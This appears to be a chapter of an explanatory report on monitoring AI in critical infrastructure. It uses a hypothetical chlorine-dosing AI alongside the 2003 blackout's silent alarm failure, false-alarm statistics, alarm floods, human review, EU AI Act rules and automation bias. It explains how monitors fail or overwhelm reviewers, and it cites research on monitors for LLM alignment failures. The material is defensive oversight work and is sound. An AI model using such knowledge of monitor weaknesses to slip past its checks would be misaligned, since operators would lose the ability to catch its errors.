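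Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which a detector can learn. One is that all unfamiliar data lies at least some minimum distance from the familiar data. For example, a detector can learn to flag a recommended dose of 9 milligrams because it is far from anything in the chlorine works' records. They conclude that operators should use different detectors for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere.

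The theorems concern only unfamiliar data, not the AI's mistakes on familiar data.

### The silent alarm failure of August 2003

A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing, and the lack of alerts then looks the same as normal operation. This happened before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected an area with an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

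The software that failed was conventional, not AI. It belonged to a control system that FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had used since 1995. It was designed to alert operators with sounds and on-screen signals when equipment changed state or a measurement passed its limit. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reported that FirstEnergy later installed fixes from the vendor, General Electric.

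The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, says that the alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event. New data piled up behind that event, and no more alarms reached FirstEnergy's control room. Most of the control system kept working and collecting accurate readings. If the operators had known about the failure, they could have searched the screens by hand, though slowly. FirstEnergy had not set up any warning for a failure of the alarm system itself.

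At 14:32 a neighbouring company, AEP, called FirstEnergy about a line between them that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm. When AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm the event, an operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarms.

When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Paper charts in the control room got their data from the same computers. The paper kept moving, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid values, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

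Automatic pages alerted the computer staff to the server failures, but the staff did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the staff restarted the main server. Its diagnostics showed every expected program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was still frozen, and they did not check with the control room. Another investigation report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, adds that better communication would not have been enough, because without regular tests of the alarm program, the computer staff could not have known about its failure for at least the first 40 minutes.

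Meanwhile, overgrown trees were causing short circuits on FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines. The company lost three lines, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. MISO, which oversaw reliability in the region, had its own monitoring tool, but nobody had entered the first loss into the tool's model of the grid, so the tool, like the software that had no record of the repair crew, was working from incomplete information. It treated the first line as still in service and did not predict that losing the second would cause an overload.

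A FirstEnergy operator did not tell the computer staff that something was "seriously sick" until 15:42. At 16:05:57 another major line disconnected, and the failures began to spread across the region. The Task Force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have averted the blackout. The alarm failure was one of several causes, along with poor tree trimming and a lack of emergency training, but it left the operators unaware that they needed to act.

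### Heartbeat signals and planted test faults

A heartbeat is a short message that a monitor sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. A separate device sounds an alarm if the message does not arrive. At the chlorine works, the monitor could send one after each of its 1,440 daily checks, and a timer could alert the operator if two minutes pass without one. The timer needs its own computer and power supply, because a fault that stops the monitor could otherwise stop the timer too.

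A heartbeat is safer if the monitor sends it only after finishing a check and includes the time of the newest data it has processed. FirstEnergy's restart diagnostics confirmed that the alarm program was running, but the program was not processing any alarms. A heartbeat that confirmed only that the program was running would have continued while no alarms appeared on the screens.

Even a monitor that completes every check may fail to detect anything, perhaps because someone has entered the wrong threshold. A planted test fault can reveal this. The works sends the monitor a false recommendation of 9 milligrams per litre, which is blocked from reaching the pump, and checks that a flag appears on the operator's screen. This tests the whole path from the data to the operator. If FirstEnergy had sent a test event through its alarm system every ten minutes, it would probably have discovered the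 failure by about 14:25, some 40 minutes before it lost the first of the three lines.

Planted faults can also show how often a monitor misses errors, but this takes many tests. If it catches all of n independent planted faults, the highest miss rate still consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 catches out of 20, the miss rate could still be 14 percent. After 100 out of 100, it could be 3 percent.

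These figures apply only to the kinds of fault that staff plant. A monitor that catches every dose of 9 milligrams may still miss a harmful dose of 2.0, so the tests should include plausible errors, slow drift, faulty shared sensors and faults that the monitor's developers did not use in training. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trains monitors for language models on a deliberately narrow set of examples, then tests them on kinds of failure that the set left out. The chlorine works could do the same by withholding its records of one type of fault, such as a blocked dosing line, from the developers and using them only for testing.

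## Setting the alarm threshold when real errors are rare

Planted faults test how many errors a monitor misses. A monitor that flagged every recommendation would pass all of these tests, so the chlorine works also has to count false alarms. The alarm threshold sets the balance between missed errors and false alarms.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the chlorine monitor scores each recommendation for how unusual it is. The scores of correct recommendations follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful ones follow a curve of the same width centred on 3.97. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. If one recommendation in 2,000 is harmful, the works can expect 0.72 harmful recommendations a day, or 263 a year.

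| Flag scores above | Harmful doses caught | Correct doses flagged | Flags a day | Precision | Harmful doses missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 98% | 2.3% | 33 | 2.1% | 6 |
| 2.33 | 95% | 1% | 15 | 4.5% | 13 |
| 3.00 | 83% | 0.13% | 2.5 | 24% | 44 |
| 3.38 | 72% | 0.04% | 1 | 50% | 73 |

Engineers plot the second column against the third as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the works to a different point on the same curve. To catch more errors without more false alarms, the works needs a monitor that separates the two groups of scores more widely.

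### Why most flags are false alarms

At a threshold of 2.33, the monitor catches 95 percent of the 0.72 harmful recommendations, or 0.68 a day. It also flags 1 percent of the 1,439 correct ones, or 14.4 a day. That makes about 15 flags a day, of which about 4.5 percent are real. The general formula is:

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of errors the monitor catches, and f is the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct results it flags.

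People tend to leave b out when they estimate such figures by intuition, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the argument to software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. If the detector caught every intrusive record and wrongly flagged one ordinary record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised 100 false alarms a day and one alarm for each intrusion, only about 2 percent would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when the alarm went off.

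Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector far more than the detection rate does. The same is true at the chlorine works. Catching every harmful dose instead of 95 percent would raise precision only from 4.5 to 4.8 percent, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 8.7 percent. For half the flags to be real while the monitor still catches 95 percent of errors, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05 percent. Raising the threshold also brings precision to 50 percent (last row of the table), but the monitor would then miss 73 harmful doses a year instead of 13.

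CISA recommends comparing the false-alarm rate with the base rate of harmful recommendations. Here, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means 20 false alarms for every harmful recommendation the AI makes. CISA's fictional plan for a maintenance AI requires erroneous alarms to be "rare" but gives no number, so a rate of 1 percent could seem rare enough.

The calculation treats each minute separately, although real faults often last longer. If harmful recommendations came in runs of ten, the works would have about 26 episodes a year, so on most days every flag would be false.

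### Measuring a low false-alarm rate

Published false-alarm rates from AI monitors in working utilities are scarce, and results from simulators may not hold in real plants. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely set the false-alarm rate at 0.1 percent and then measured how many disturbances each detector caught. On the simulator, the classical statistical detectors caught every disturbance of six of the seven kinds. On the real facility, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural networks did worst. The disturbances imitated deliberate attacks, but a utility that relies on a vendor's simulator results for accidental faults takes a similar risk.

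A low false-alarm rate is also hard to prove. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a paper on detecting undisclosed computing by its effect on power lines, notes that 336 hours without a false alarm show only that the hourly rate is below about 0.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even one false alarm a day on each of 200,000 lines would add up to about 6 million a month.

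By the same formula, if recommendations are independent of one another, the chlorine monitor would have to pass about 6,000 correct ones in a row to show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.05 percent. That would take a little over four days. But four dry days in June would reveal little about the false-alarm rate during a storm. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes TAMIS, an anomaly detector used in electricity production, and reports that unfamiliar events cause most of its false alarms. A trial therefore needs to include storms, maintenance and changes of season.

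### When a flag justifies action

Whether a precision of 4.5 percent is too low depends on what the works does in response to a flag. Let p be the chance that a flagged recommendation is harmful, F the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of ignoring a real error. Acting on the flag costs (1 − p) × F on average, and ignoring it costs p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

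act if p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a review costs 50, a needless shutdown costs 50,000 and a missed fault costs 500,000, in any currency.

| Response to a flag | Calculation | Break-even chance of a real error | Worthwhile at 4.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by an expert | 50 / 500,050 | 0.01% | Yes |
| Shutdown | 50,000 / 550,000 | 9.1% | No |

Ignoring a flag would cost about 23,000 on average, far more than reviewing it. Shutting down the works for every flag would waste about 48,000 per flag, more than it would save.

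The rule assumes that the action prevents all the harm and costs nothing when the error is real. If a justified shutdown also costs 50,000, the break-even rises to 10 percent. A review prevents harm only if the reviewer recognises the error. The break-even also depends heavily on the cost of a missed fault, which is hard to estimate for something like unsafe drinking water. If a missed fault costs 2 million instead of 500,000, the break-even for a shutdown falls to 2.4 percent, and the same flag would justify shutting down. A needless shutdown can also be dangerous, and CISA warns that alarm errors may cause safety incidents as well as unnecessary downtime.

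The 4.5 percent is an average over all flags. In the bell-curve example, a recommendation that scores just above 2.33 has a 0.2 percent chance of being harmful, and one that scores 4 has a 60 percent chance. The works could send most flags to an expert and shut down only for scores above 3.32, where the chance passes 9.1 percent, because there may be no time for a review. Even then, it would shut down slightly more than once a day, and more than half of the shutdowns would be needless. An AI that makes a harmful recommendation on most days is poorly suited to automatic control, whatever the threshold.

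Applying the same rule to reviews would lower the threshold to 1.58 and produce about 83 flags a day from this one monitor. The rule includes the cost of each review but assumes someone is always free to do it.

### Twenty monitors in one control room

A works with 20 such monitors, each checking an AI with the same error rate, would receive about 300 flags a day, or one every five minutes. If the monitors made their mistakes independently, at least one would raise a false alarm in 18 percent of minutes. The formula for s independent monitors, each with false-alarm rate f, is:

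chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)ˢ

*A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) examines the same problem in water pipe networks. If an operator flags any reading outside the middle 95 percent of a sensor's past values, each sensor has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. With 20 independent sensors, the chance of at least one false alarm at any moment is 64 percent. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted rate by the number of sensors, which gives 0.25 percent each here. When sensors tend to move together, that correction is too strict, so the detector misses more leaks. Testing all the sensors jointly, with a statistic closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, lets the operator choose a single false-alarm rate for the whole network.

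Control rooms had too many alarms long before they had AI. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999 and released a fourth edition in December 2024, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation has a standard called ISA-18.2. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their benchmarks together:

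- The target is about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console. About two is "sub-optimal", and more than two is poor.
- More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A console should spend less than 1 percent of its time in flood.
- About 80 percent of alarms should have low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high.

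The first benchmark assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant respond. Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* gives the daily equivalents as about 150 alarms, which is likely to be acceptable, and about 300, the "maximum manageable". The 20 monitors alone would reach that maximum, leaving no room for ordinary alarms from pumps and tanks. The benchmarks are for large plants with central control rooms, so a small waterworks whose operators have other duties may need a lower limit.

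A low daily average can hide bursts of alarms that come too fast for operators to handle. Hollifield, an alarm-management consultant, gives the example of a week that averaged 138 alarms a day but included 118 alarms in one 40-minute period and 134 in another half-hour. Operators were likely to miss 182 of the alarms in those two periods, counting every alarm beyond the first ten in each ten minutes. The chlorine works could have the same problem during a storm, when muddy water would make many of its monitors raise flags at once.

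### Alarm floods at Milford Haven and on ships

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes several failures. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, the screens gave operators no proper overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. There were also too many alarms, which made the operators' response less effective.

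HSE's general advice in *Why is alarm management an issue?* is that every alarm should be useful and relevant, have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. A monitor whose flags are 95 percent false is unlikely to meet the first requirement.

Recent measurements from ships show that working alarm systems can produce far more alarms than the benchmarks allow. Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, analysed engine-room alarms on 11 ships. One cruise ship averaged about 2,500 alarms a day, with a peak of about 22,500. Every ship exceeded ten alarms in at least one ten-minute period, and the count in each ship's worst period ranged from 21 to 4,691. The researchers also cite the investigation into a blackout on the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, when about 1,000 alarms went off within ten seconds.

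When asked about the ten alarms they saw most often, 65 officers on 15 ships reported that only 29 percent required them to act. Among engineering officers, 38 percent said that during a major fault they always had to accept alarms without time to read and understand them. These were conventional alarms, so the figures do not measure the accuracy of AI monitors. They describe the workload that AI monitors would add to in a control room with similar alarm problems.

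### Grouping, ranking and delaying alarms

Grouping combines related alarms into one message. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system that has filtered and grouped alerts for a cloud-computing company since February 2024. The filter cut one system's alerts from 300,000 to about 15,000 a day. Every minute, the software decides whether the remaining alerts need an engineer. If they do, it groups the main ones and suggests a cause; otherwise it sends nothing. The filter's F1 score on critical alerts was 0.92. If its errors were evenly split between dropping critical alerts and wrongly keeping others, it would drop about 8 percent of the critical alerts.

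Grouping flags can also hide an unrelated fault that happens at the same time. If the chlorine works grouped all flags from a storm under "muddy water", an operator might not notice that the chlorine probe had also failed.

Another way to combine flags is to alert the operator only when several detectors agree. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) tested detectors on data from the French power company EDF and found that many raised the same false alarms, which this rule would not remove. Most detectors caught the obvious clusters of anomalies, but few caught the isolated ones, which the rule would therefore tend to discard. One shared false alarm, on 20 March 2007, coincided with a high river flow and a spring tide, which favour clogging. Staff may have prevented an emergency reactor shutdown by acting early, in which case the detectors flagged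 a real hazard that the records count as a false alarm. EDF has not put any of the tested methods into operation.

Ranking puts the most serious cases first. Before TAMIS, the experts who monitored electricity production struggled mainly with the number of alarms. TAMIS now gives them a daily report that ranks the deviations, and they say it helps them focus on the most critical ones. A slow drift may stay near the bottom of such a list for months because each day's deviation is small. A daily report would also arrive far too late to correct a wrong chlorine dose.

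A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting to see whether a problem lasts. If the chlorine monitor had to flag two recommendations in a row before it alerted anyone, and its false alarms were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, or from 14 a day to about one a week. But the monitor would miss any harmful dose that lasted one minute, and it would report longer ones at least a minute late. After a storm, muddy water can trigger false alarms for hours, so the second flag adds little evidence. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* also says that accumulating evidence helps only if the false alarms are independent and their rate is known.

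A more elaborate way to delay an alarm is to average the readings over several periods of different lengths. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) used this method on signals from a nuclear reactor. It kept false alarms below 1 percent on all normal data and was 93 percent accurate on data containing false readings. On readings taken every second, a rate of 1 percent would still mean 864 flagged seconds a day. Acting on every signal is costly when real intrusions are rare, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies waiting-time rules as a compromise between the two.

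Operators can also silence an alarm themselves. The IChemE Safety Centre describes a controlled version called shelving, which hides a nuisance alarm for a limited time. On the cruise ship that averaged 2,500 alarms a day, officers silenced many alarms without acknowledging them, and a silenced alarm did not sound again if the same problem returned.

Repairing the cause of an alarm reduces alarms without hiding anything. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues report a seven-day campaign against the ten most frequent alarms on one cruise ship. The crew and a researcher dealt with six of them, which had produced about 21 percent of all alarms over the previous six months. Two of the ten were temperature alarms in the steam plant, caused by two incorrectly installed valves that made their controllers work in reverse. Raising the alarm threshold would have reduced the alarms without fixing the controllers.

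## Expert review of flagged results before action

Grouping, ranking and repairs reduce the number of flags, but a person or an automated system still has to respond to the rest. For the chlorine monitor, that means about 15 flags a day at a threshold of 2.33.

### Reasons for review

About 14 of the 15 daily flags are false alarms, so software that rejected every flagged dose would nearly always reject a correct one. With so many false alarms, a shutdown after every flag isn't justified, but a less disruptive response may be. Software could keep the previous dose for a few minutes after each flag, usually with little harm, and an expert could then decide what to do next.

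A wrong response can also hurt the people who depend on the supply. For example, the AI might correctly recommend 3.6 milligrams of chlorine per litre after a storm, and the monitor might flag it. If software went back to the usual 2.0, the works would send out muddy water with too little chlorine in it. A shutdown would stop the supply once the storage tanks ran empty, and dirty groundwater can seep into pipes that have lost pressure. An expert who knows about the storm can avoid both outcomes.

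But people choose wrong responses too. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut down automatically after maintenance workers accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a relief valve then opened as designed but jammed, letting cooling water drain out. The operators, surrounded by alarms, thought there was too much water. They switched off backup pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

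Reviewers are most useful when they know something that isn't in the data, such as the paper permit for a crew working on a power line. CISA lists the context that operators provide as a benefit of involving them in decisions. At Three Mile Island, however, the operators had less information than the automatic system, which received the level of cooling water in the steam generator. The control room had no direct display of that level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. A reviewer at the chlorine works who has only the readings that the AI and the monitor already use can add judgement but no new facts.

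The last reason is accountability. CISA writes, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," meaning the physical safety of the plant and the people around it. A public inquiry cannot hold a dosing model accountable, but it can hold a person accountable even if they did not approve each dose. For example, a manager who raised the chlorine monitor's threshold from 2.00 to 3.38 would increase the number of harmful doses it misses from 6 to 73 a year, and that decision could matter more than anything the expert on the night shift does.

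### Delay, volume and blame

The alarm benchmarks allow ten minutes for one alarm. If a review takes that long, 15 reviews take two and a half hours, so the works would spend about a tenth of each day running on a held dose while it waited for a decision. This is acceptable if the water changes slowly. Equipment that must act within seconds needs an automatic fallback instead.

The number of flags is a harder problem. The 20 monitors in the earlier example would raise 300 flags a day, which would take 50 hours to review. The works would need more than two experts on duty at all times doing nothing else, whereas teams of four run the Hwaseong plant. Participants in the workshops for Rao and colleagues' report mentioned the cost of keeping a person in the loop and the difficulty of hiring qualified experts.

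Staffing affects how many errors get through. Suppose the works can spare one hour of expert time a day for the chlorine monitor, enough for six reviews. To limit flags to six a day, it would have to raise the threshold to about 2.68 and would miss about 26 harmful doses a year instead of 13. Otherwise, experts would have to rush their reviews or leave some flags unreviewed.

The third objection concerns blame. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

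Two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes. But other people had designed the control room, told workers to cut corners when testing valves, and kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe that maintenance workers were trying to clear.

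The same could happen at the chlorine works. If an expert approved a harmful dose at the end of a busy shift, the log would include the expert's name but might omit that the manager had cut the night staff or that the probe was overdue for cleaning. Review can still be useful, but the works should give reviewers real control over the outcome and record the threshold, the staffing and any known faults alongside each decision.

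### One review, step by step

Suppose at 02:10 on a dry night, the probe at the outlet shows chlorine falling from 1.0 to 0.5 milligrams per litre. Flow, temperature and cloudiness are steady. The AI raises its recommended dose from 2.0 to 2.6, and the monitor flags the increase.

The software withholds the recommendation and keeps the last safe dose, 2.0. It should keep the dose per litre constant, not the pump speed, so that the pump still speeds up if more water flows through. The most recent unflagged dose may not be safe. If dirt had built up slowly on the probe, the AI might have been overdosing for hours before the monitor noticed. A better choice is the dose in use when someone last confirmed the chlorine level by hand, provided the water has not changed much since. The hold also needs a time limit, after which the fallback takes over.

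The reviewer then checks a screen showing the held recommendation, the current dose, the past day's readings and how often similar flags have been correct. CISA suggests that operators ask for AI outputs to come with a clear account of how the system reached them, but considers it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology. The reviewer therefore needs the readings as well as any explanation. In this case, the readings show that only the chlorine level has changed.

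The reviewer next makes a check that does not depend on the suspect probe. CISA recommends training staff to test AI outputs against other sources, such as temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. Here the reviewer phones a technician at the outlet, who tests a water sample by hand and finds 1.0 milligram per litre. The reviewer must also be willing to believe the result, unlike the FirstEnergy operator who dismissed AEP's call in 2003.

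The reviewer has four options.

| Decision | When it fits | What the pump does |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The hand test confirms that chlorine has fallen to 0.5 | Delivers the recommended 2.6 |
| Correct | Chlorine has fallen, but less than the probe shows | Delivers a dose that the reviewer calculates, such as 2.2 |
| Reject | The cause has already passed, such as a brief rinse of the probe | Stays at 2.0 until the AI's next recommendation |
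| Switch to manual | The cause will last, such as a dirty probe | Delivers the dose the operator sets until the repair is finished |

The sample shows that the water is fine and the probe is wrong. Rejecting this one recommendation would achieve little, because the AI would use the same faulty reading a minute later. The reviewer switches to manual control at 2.0 and asks the technician to clean the probe.

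The log entry records the time, the probe reading, the result of the hand test, the decision and the reason. If it recorded only "rejected", nobody could tell later whether the AI, the probe or the monitor had been at fault. CISA advises giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from ordinary users and machines. An investigator can then tell which commands came from the AI and which from a person.

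Review verdicts can also improve the monitor. In a month, the works would collect about 450 reviewed flags, of which about 20 should be real. The works could use them to check whether precision is 4.5 percent and find out which causes produce the most false alarms. Using the verdicts to retrain the monitor is riskier. If reviewers wrongly accept harmful doses, the monitor will learn to treat those doses as normal. The verdicts also contain no examples of errors the monitor missed.

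### Expertise and authority of the reviewer

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires organisations that use systems it classes as high-risk to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

A competent reviewer at the chlorine works can calculate a dose without the AI. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so reviewers should regularly practise manual dosing. They also need to know the conditions for which the developer designed the AI and how often the monitor is wrong. Few people understand both water chemistry and machine learning, so the reviewer may need a software specialist on call. The reviewer and the specialist also have to talk to each other, which FirstEnergy's computer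 staff and operators failed to do in 2003.

Authority means being able to reject a recommendation or stop the AI without a manager's approval. Production targets can undermine this authority even if the rules grant it. An expert who expects a reprimand for every needless hold has a reason to approve doubtful doses. Support includes enough time for each review, a working test kit and someone at the site whom the expert can reach by phone.

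### Errors among the unflagged results

Reviewing flags does not catch the 13 or so harmful recommendations a year that the monitor misses at a threshold of 2.33. Random checks of unflagged recommendations would find few of them. The AI makes about 1,425 unflagged recommendations a day. If the works checked 50 of them, it would examine 3.5 percent and find a harmful one roughly every two years. At thirty seconds a check, each discovery would take more than 300 hours of work. The check would also usually come after the pump had delivered the dose, too late to prevent the problem.

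Even if a year's 18,250 random checks found no errors, the monitor could still be missing about 85 harmful doses a year, at 95 percent confidence, by the formula used for planted faults. Random checks are better at revealing a large failure. If the monitor stopped flagging anything, they would find a harmful recommendation about every 40 days, though a planted test fault would reveal the problem much sooner.

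The works can find more errors by checking recommendations that score just below the threshold. About 18 a day score between 2.00 and 2.33. Checking all of them would find about 7 of the 13 errors missed each year, with less than half the work of 50 random checks. But this would never find a harmful dose that looks ordinary, so the works should keep some random checks.

Testing the water by hand at fixed times can catch problems that the monitor misses. Many faults last for hours, such as a dirty probe that gives both the AI and the monitor false readings. A test every four hours would catch any unsafe chlorine level at the outlet that lasted at least that long, regardless of the monitor's score.

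### What the rules require

Most of the official texts require organisations to make human oversight possible, rather than requiring a person to review particular results before anyone acts on them.

CISA's voluntary guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Where an AI does update control logic, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state to set points at which a person intervenes. This is close to reviewing flagged results, but the guidance leaves operators to decide which events require a person.

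The AI Act is binding, and its main provision on this subject, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The article does not require anyone to review every flag.

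Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human review of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. The Act has no equivalent rule for infrastructure decisions, such as setting a chlorine dose or issuing a switching command.

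These duties do not yet apply to infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes infrastructure. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city waterworks might therefore have until 2030, while a private company that left its AI unchanged might never have to comply.

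The infrastructure category covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These uses are included because a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*. Under the amended definition, a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. The chlorine AI would probably qualify, because a wrong dose could make people ill. But McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the category as narrow, because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

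The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples, some of which concern monitors.

| Use of AI | High-risk in the draft? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water system | Yes | It is a safety component in the water supply |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdowns | Yes | None beyond the description |
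| Detecting anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | No | It only adds to the operator's decision-making |
| Warning a grid control centre of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Forecasting electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |

The two examples of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart, and one seems to be low-risk partly because of the human check. If so, a utility could keep its monitor from being classified as high-risk by having an operator check the flags. The Act's requirements for competent, well-supported oversight would then not apply to that monitor, even though its classification depended on the operator's check. The monitored AI could still be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court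 of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Rules for individual sectors are still developing. The New York Public Service Commission's order of September 2026 requires utilities to disclose how they use AI, which could help the commission decide what to regulate. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, new detailed rules on AI safety components in European civil aviation will have to take into account the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including the duty in Article 14 to make oversight possible.

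Specialists also don't agree on how much review people should do. In March 2026, Rao and colleagues listed how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. Their report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly, and another asked who could act on the finding. The report is most relevant to generative AI, so it is weaker evidence about dosing models. But CISA describes a similar gap in operational technology, where international AI standards still mostly cover office computing. For now, each utility has to decide which flags need human review and how long the plant can wait for it.

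## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

A reviewer with the right training, authority and time can still make the wrong decision. Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong prompt even though other information contradicts it. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. The FirstEnergy operator made this second kind of error in 2003 when telling AEP that there was no problem because there had been no alarms.

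### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error in 80 university students. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also based a 1999 paper on the experiment. Each student flew a simple simulated aircraft for a little over an hour, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button in response to each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

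Half of the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
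| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved overall performance because it was usually right. But students who had it missed 41 percent of the events it did not announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Only one student ignored all six of the aid's wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map missed more events and followed more wrong instructions.

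A water works that installs a monitor should therefore not expect its staff to notice unflagged errors as often as they did before.

### How far the results apply to professionals

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that training and instructions could not prevent the bias. It also found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick task did in Skitka's experiment.

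More recent evidence suggests automation bias is weaker in people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of bias or none.

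*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, reports that AI support generally improved their performance and that clear automation bias occurred in about 7 percent of cases. The pathologists were more inclined to keep their first judgement when the AI disagreed, whether or not the AI was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, likewise found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. That experiment tested only commission errors, so it doesn't show how well people catch problems that an AI fails to mention.

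AI advice is newer in control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes its use by power-grid operators as "still in its infancy". One of the first such tools, GridOptions, offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line. Choosing among plans is a different task from accepting or rejecting a single answer, so error rates from the medical and military studies may not apply.

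Like the pathologists, reviewers at the chlorine works would know their subject and be responsible for the result. But they would also have other duties, and about 95 percent of the flags they reviewed would be false alarms.

### Rare errors and attention

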